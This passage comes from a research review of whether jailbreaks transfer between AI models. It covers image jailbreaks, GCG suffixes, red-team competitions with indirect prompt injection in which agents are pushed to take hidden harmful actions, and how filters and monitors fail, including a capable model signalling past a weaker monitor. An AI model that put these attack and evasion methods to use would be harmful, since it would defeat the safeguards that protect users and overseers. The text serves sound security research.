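Every image jailbroke the surrogate model it was built on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had safety training. Hardly any affected another model, even one that shared an encoder or a language model with the surrogate. The target's safety training made no difference either, so strong safeguards can't explain why the images failed to transfer.

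Attacking several surrogates at once didn't improve transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues built one image against each of three sets of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight of its surrogates on new requests, but none of the models outside the set. Finding each image took about as many steps as attacking a single model. Because the images worked on all their surrogates, this was clearly a failure of transfer, which is less certain for the poor results of many joint suffix searches. A lack of momentum doesn't explain the failure either, since the optimiser, Adam, uses it.

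They then looked for the point at which transfer would begin, using models that were nearly the same:

- **Extra training data:** When two models started from identical parts and one trained on additional data, the image raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the surrogate was about 87.5%.
- **Longer training:** An image built on a model after one pass through its training data lost its effect as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack.
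- **A different training order:** Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model. An image built on a model that skipped this stage had no effect on an otherwise identical model that included it.

An ensemble finally helped when all the surrogates were near-copies of the target. With eight of them, the harmfulness score came close to its maximum, except on the model with the different training order. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model.

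An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues claimed that image jailbreaks transfer between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this because the paper relied on phrase matching and gave no rates for unattacked models. They sent one of the paper's published example requests to the same target model without any image and got a nearly identical answer.

One explanation they offer is that an image gives the search too much freedom. They estimate that there are about 10^100 possible suffixes of the usual length and about 10^2,000,000 possible images, so a search over images can easily find one that exploits quirks of its surrogates. But the number of possible images can't be the whole reason, because the attacks by Jia and colleagues transferred well even though each picture could be altered in about 10^229,000 ways (150,528 values, each with up to 33 levels within the limit).

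Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. This limitation matters because the choice of method greatly affected how well misdescription attacks transferred. In the 2026 tests, two older attacks scored under 1%, while a newer one averaged 75% with the same surrogates, pixel limit and number of steps.

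### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why the image jailbreaks failed. It distinguishes data-space attacks on the input, which all models receive in the same form, from representation-space attacks on a model's internal representation of that input, which other models may not share.

For example, suppose a network computes a representation φ(x) and then an output f(x) = w · φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. A data-space attack changes only x, so it transfers perfectly.

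Adding a change δ directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For example, if w = δ = (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ = (0, 1), so the attack shifts the first output by 1 and the second by 0. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network typically has about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second, or just over 1% for H = 4,096. It is also as likely to push the second network's output in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

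Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels transferred between them, but changes to the internal layers hardly did, except occasionally at the first layer. For language models they used soft prompts, which are optimised vectors fed directly into the model in place of tokens. These mostly failed on independently developed models of the same width. They often transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model, which had different amounts and kinds of further training but almost identical representations. The researchers list as a limitation that the soft prompts varied a lot in strength from run to run, even on the models they were optimised on.

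On this view, text is an input that vision-language models share, while a picture acts more like a disturbance inside the model. Two experiments by Gupta and colleagues on Prismatic models support this. They built GCG suffixes on pairs of models and tried them, without any picture, on 14 others. Success on individual targets ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the language model was the same. The suffixes transferred far better than image jailbreaks did in the same family. Gupta and colleagues also bypassed the projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks did transfer. Image jailbreaks therefore seem to lose their effect at the projector, which fits their failure to transfer between models that differed only in how their projectors were trained.

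### Does the distinction explain both results?

Taken literally, the distinction between data-space and representation-space attacks doesn't explain why misdescription transferred and image jailbreaks didn't. Both alter pixels, and every model receives the same pixels. Both should therefore transfer if altering pixels counts as a data-space attack, and neither should if it acts like a representation-space attack.

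A small extension of the toy case explains both. Suppose an altered picture x′ has the same representation as a picture of a dog, so φ(x′) = φ(x_dog). Then Q⁻¹φ(x′) = Q⁻¹φ(x_dog), and a second model that recognises the dog in x_dog will also recognise one in x′, whatever Q is. The attack transfers because it imitates something that every competent model has learned to interpret. Transfer requires encoders that extract similar features, which is plausible when they train on similar pictures and captions, but it doesn't require similar projectors or language models.

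Schaeffer and colleagues built their image jailbreaks by searching for any pixels that produce the right activity in one particular language model, not by imitating an ordinary picture. Another model's projector has learned to handle ordinary pictures in much the same way, but nothing in its training makes it handle these unusual ones similarly. This would explain why sharing an encoder didn't help the jailbreaks transfer, and perhaps why the attack on Bard that used complete vision-language models did worse than the one that used encoders alone.

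One result that fits less well comes from a 2024 study by Rando and others. According to Gupta and colleagues, it found that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start instead of attaching a separate encoder with a projector. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they tested only models with projectors.

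The two bodies of work differ in technique as well as aim. The successful misdescription attacks limited the pixel changes, varied the image during the search and used methods refined over several years, while Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairly plain search. These differences could explain some of the contrast in results. Settling this would require pursuing both aims with the same surrogates, targets, pixel limit and augmentation, which none of these studies did.

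## How widely do the safeguards of different language models share weaknesses?

Many attackers write readable jailbreak prompts by hand instead of optimising suffixes. For example, they may give the model a role to play or claim an authority they don't have. The systems they attack often include filters that check requests and answers, so an attack may fail even if the model complies.

Two models share a weakness only if the same attacks succeed on both more often than they would by chance, so both models can be easy to jailbreak without sharing many weaknesses.

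### Measuring joint failure

Suppose researchers try 1,000 attacks on models A and B. On A 100 succeed, on B 80 succeed, and 40 succeed on both. B fails on 8% of all the attacks, so if the two models' failures were unrelated, about 8 of the 100 attacks that beat A would also beat B. The actual number is five times higher:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.08) = 5

Most transfer experiments can't produce this ratio, because researchers test B only on the attacks that worked on A. If 40 of those 100 attacks succeeded on B, they would report a transfer rate of 40%. But they would get the same rate if B failed on 40% of all attacks and shared no weakness with A. To find out whether the models share weaknesses, they would also have to test B on the 900 attacks that failed on A.

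Pooling successful attacks from several models causes a different error. Suppose that of 1,000 attacks, 100 beat one model, 80 beat the other, and 40 beat both. If a benchmark keeps only the 140 attacks that beat at least one model, we would expect 100 × 80 / 140 = 57 joint failures by chance, so the actual 40 looks low. The models seem to have opposite weaknesses only because the benchmark leaves out the 860 attacks that failed on both.

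Models' answers also vary at random, so some attacks that succeeded once against A would fail if repeated. This makes it unfair to compare B's success rate on them with 100% for A. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by choosing the most effective attacks based on half of a model's answers and measuring their success on the other half.

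Even an unbiased ratio doesn't show that two models have the same specific flaw. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 attacks are strong and succeed independently 50% of the time on A and 40% on B, while the other 800 never work. On average, 100 attacks would succeed on A, 80 on B and 40 on both, as before. The fivefold excess would then arise only because some attacks are stronger than others.

### Separately trained copies of a model

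In an unusually controlled experiment, Chang and colleagues compared how often any two models failed to refuse the same jailbreak prompts. They started with 75 models of about a billion parameters each, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of pretraining data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

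The table gives the average correlation between two models' results, corrected for random variation in their answers. The last column gives the success rate on one model of the 10% of prompts that worked best on the other, as a fraction of their success rate on that other model.

| What the two models shared | Correlation | Relative success of the best prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
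| The same pretraining data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Strong jailbreaks worked almost as well on a separately trained model, even one trained on different data, but their ranking was less stable. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a second in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. A random pick would match about 1% of the time.

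Chang and colleagues also tested how much of the agreement arose because some attacks were stronger than others. For 1,212 prompts that combined a template with a harmful request, they estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, then subtracted both effects. This widened the gap between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models from separate runs from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation for separately trained models can't have been much above 0.475 after the subtraction. Much of their agreement evidently came from a general vulnerability to strong templates and easy requests.

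The pretraining data affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%).

These figures probably overstate the overlap between commercial models. All 150 models had the same architecture and, in the main comparison, learned to refuse from the same examples, while companies use their own designs and safety training. The models were also tiny by current standards, and any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal counted as a safeguard failure, even if it was useless to an attacker.

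### Transfer between companies

The largest tests on commercial models come from public competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies. The models acted as agents that could use simulated tools, and participants tried to make them break rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

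The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on many others, and the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks that had beaten almost any other model. Models from the same company had similar weaknesses, but attacks also transferred between companies. A single template with only minor changes succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

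Gray Swan ran a later competition on indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing this to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 272,000 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

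The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one once on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | Over 10% on every other model except Claude Opus 4.5 (1% to 5%) |
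| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The range in the first row includes other Claude models, but its lower end of 44% applies to every other company's models too. That figure is based on only 44 attacks, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The last row covers only transfer between companies, because Qwen3 VL was the only Alibaba model in the test.

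Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the original competition, so nobody had selected attacks for working on it. About 16% of the whole collection succeeded on it, compared with at least 44% of the attacks that had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that worked on Opus were therefore at least 2.7 times as likely to work on Gemini 3 Pro as a typical attack in the collection. This is only a rough comparison with chance, because every attack in the collection had already succeeded on some model.

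Differences in attack strength could explain much of this excess. An attack has to be strong to beat Opus, and a strong attack should also work on weaker models, as in the example with 200 strong attacks. Angell and colleagues had also found that an attack's strength on one open model helped predict its success on another. Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weak ones than the reverse, which would be harder to explain if models mainly had different specific flaws. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which uses jailbreaks built from simulated conversations, also reports uneven transfer between open models.

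Few attacks transferred to Opus. The published rate of 2.5% represents about 67 successes, but it includes the 44 attacks that had already worked against Opus, and at least half of those worked again. That leaves at most about 45 successes among the other 2,635 attacks, or 1.7%. Some of these came from other Claude models, so the transfer rate from other companies' models must be lower.

Transfer may have looked more common than it was because participants could see an attack succeed on one model and adapt it to others. The most widely used template appeared in 63 very similar attacks across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios, but all 63 came from one person. These attacks show that several companies' models are vulnerable to that template, but not how often separate attackers would find the same weakness.

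A smaller comparison found little sign that models from one company share more weaknesses with each other than with other companies' models. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides possible prompts into a grid and records the cells where attacks succeed on each model. The overlap between two models is the number of cells where both fail, divided by the number where at least one does. It was 0.48 to 0.55 among three Claude models, and 0.53 to 0.56 between a Claude model and either Llama 4 Maverick or Mistral Large 3. Chance alone could produce similar figures, since two unrelated models that each failed in 70% of the grid would have an overlap of about 0.54 (0.49/0.91).

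### Do readable jailbreaks transfer better than optimised strings?

Readable jailbreaks have a better record than unreadable ones on recent commercial models, but no study has compared the two using the same starting models, targets and scoring. The closest comparison is between the second competition and the work of Hofer and colleagues, because both involve indirect prompt injection and attacks that began on a Qwen model.

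The GCG strings that Hofer and colleagues built on Qwen3-4B almost never worked on other companies' models, apart from a small effect on Gemini. Readable attacks from a competition, which had worked on the much larger Qwen3 VL, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models from other companies, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The starting model may therefore matter as much as the kind of attack. A person can write a prompt, try it on a closed model and revise it, which is how the competition produced attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can run GCG only on open models, which Dziemian and colleagues found to be generally weaker. This difference in access probably explains some of the advantage of readable jailbreaks. Meade and colleagues found, using preference-optimised surrogates, that starting from a more robust open model doesn't reliably solve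 the problem for GCG.

Readable jailbreaks plausibly transfer because they rely on abilities that companies deliberately give their models, such as following instructions and staying in a role. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the spread of similar templates reflects weaknesses in how models learn to follow instructions. An optimised string can instead exploit how one model happens to process an odd sequence of tokens, and other models may process it differently. Image attacks show a similar contrast, since altered images that imitate a real object transferred well and image jailbreaks did not.

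But optimisation doesn't always prevent transfer. Across the nine closed models in *JailBound*, average success ranged from 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. These figures aren't corrected for how well the starting prompts worked on their own. The paper compared two ways of choosing the attacks, and the more aggressive one transferred less well to all nine models. *JailBound* suggests that the most aggressive choices may overfit to the surrogate.

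Readable attacks may also survive patching better. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies block those that circulate widely. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, they therefore wrote a new version of each jailbreak based on its underlying idea. An attacker can't easily do this with a gibberish suffix, because it has no readable idea to reuse. If a company blocks the suffix, the attacker would probably have to search for another.

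### What filters, monitoring and patching change

A jailbreak that transfers to a company's model can still fail against its deployed system. An input classifier, a separate model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, can block the prompt before it reaches the main model. An output classifier can block the answer. Companies can also monitor accounts for repeated abuse and patch their safeguards once they discover an attack.

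An attacker has to get past each of these layers in a different way. A suffix search that makes a model more likely to agree isn't designed to make the prompt look harmless to an input classifier, and a gibberish suffix can make the prompt easier to detect. The search also does little to disguise a harmful answer from an output classifier. Transfer between models is therefore only one of several conditions for a successful attack on a system.

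Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off any filters that were on by default, so their transfer rates leave these layers out. Claude and GPT models were still more robust than most others, so their safeguards can't depend on filters alone. The rates measure weaknesses shared by the models themselves, and deployed systems might share fewer of them.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every complete system it tested. A universal jailbreak works across many requests to one system, so every system had a serious weakness, but not necessarily the same one.

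In two of its tests, an expert tried to jailbreak leading systems, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. The first took ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, probably because the public weakness didn't work as well on that system.

The institute links progress here to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. Since companies introduced several of these measures together, it's impossible to tell from the two tests how much each one contributed. Protection also varied by subject. A monitor designed to detect biological misuse may do nothing about other harmful requests, and the institute often found models much easier to jailbreak for those. People who download an open model can remove its filters, and the developer can't patch copies that others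 already have.

Timm and colleagues tried the same readable jailbreaks on several companies' models in June and July 2026. They made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining common techniques, and an experienced attacker designed another 500. They sent all the attacks through each company's public interface, so the test included any filters there. They counted a jailbreak as successful if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

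| Target | Successful random attacks (of 1,000) | Successful expert attacks (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

When two systems fail as often as Grok and Gemini did, a large overlap in the attacks that succeed on them is weak evidence of a shared weakness. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 succeeded on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so at least 116 succeeded on both, though not necessarily in the same area. Chance alone would produce about 178 joint successes (385 × 231 / 500), and the largest possible number is 231, only 1.3 times as many.

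The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean that, by this standard, attacks that worked on Grok or Gemini did not work on these two systems. The two could still have weaknesses in common. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly adapt to the target, which they say can be particularly effective against robust systems. They also left out GCG, so the test doesn't compare readable jailbreaks with optimised strings.

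Other tests found large differences between models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that jailbreaks widened the gaps between models that mostly behaved well without an attack, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failing 45.33% of the time. Uneven protection helps attackers who don't care which model answers because, as Timm and colleagues point out, they can try another company's system after failing with a well-protected one.

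### Could similar safeguards fail together?

Adding filters doesn't necessarily make companies' failures independent. If companies use similar classifiers, or train them on similar examples, one attack might get past several companies' filters as well as their models. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers adopt defences other companies have already described publicly. This could make weak systems much safer but also more alike.

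The earlier example, scaled up to 100,000 attacks, shows both effects. Suppose each company adds a filter that misses 10% of attacks, and that the filter is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the attack would succeed against the model.

| Filters | Succeed on A | Succeed on B | Succeed on both | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 5 |
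| Separate, with unrelated misses | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Identical | 1,000 | 800 | 400 | 8 | 50 |

Identical filters on two systems prevent 90% of the joint failures that would happen without any filter, but leave ten times as many as separate filters would. With identical filters, the ratio of joint failures to the number expected if the systems failed independently rises from 5 to 50, even though both systems have become safer, so the ratio needs to be read alongside the number of failures.

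Whether this overlap matters depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs only one system to fail has fewer options when the filters are identical, because 1,400 attacks succeed on at least one system, compared with 1,760 when the filters are separate. The overlap is more dangerous when a company uses one model to check another, because a single attack could defeat both models.

The evidence on whether similar training produces shared failures is mixed. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, using the same pretraining data raised the correlation between separate models by only 0.032. Repeating a pretraining run with the same starting weights and data order, but on different hardware and software, produced barely more agreement than an ordinary separate run. Similar pretraining data may therefore matter less than expected. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect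 of similar safety data, because all the models learned to refuse from the same examples.

Filters could also share a weakness because of their design. Companies may use a smaller model as a monitor to save money. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a capable model and an attacker might communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Two companies could have this problem even if they trained their monitors on entirely different data.

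The altered images that got past Bard's filters show that separately developed classifiers can fail on the same inputs. But the filters around current language models mostly judge text. The competition results can't show whether these miss the same attacks, because the organisers of the later competition asked for the filters to be switched off.
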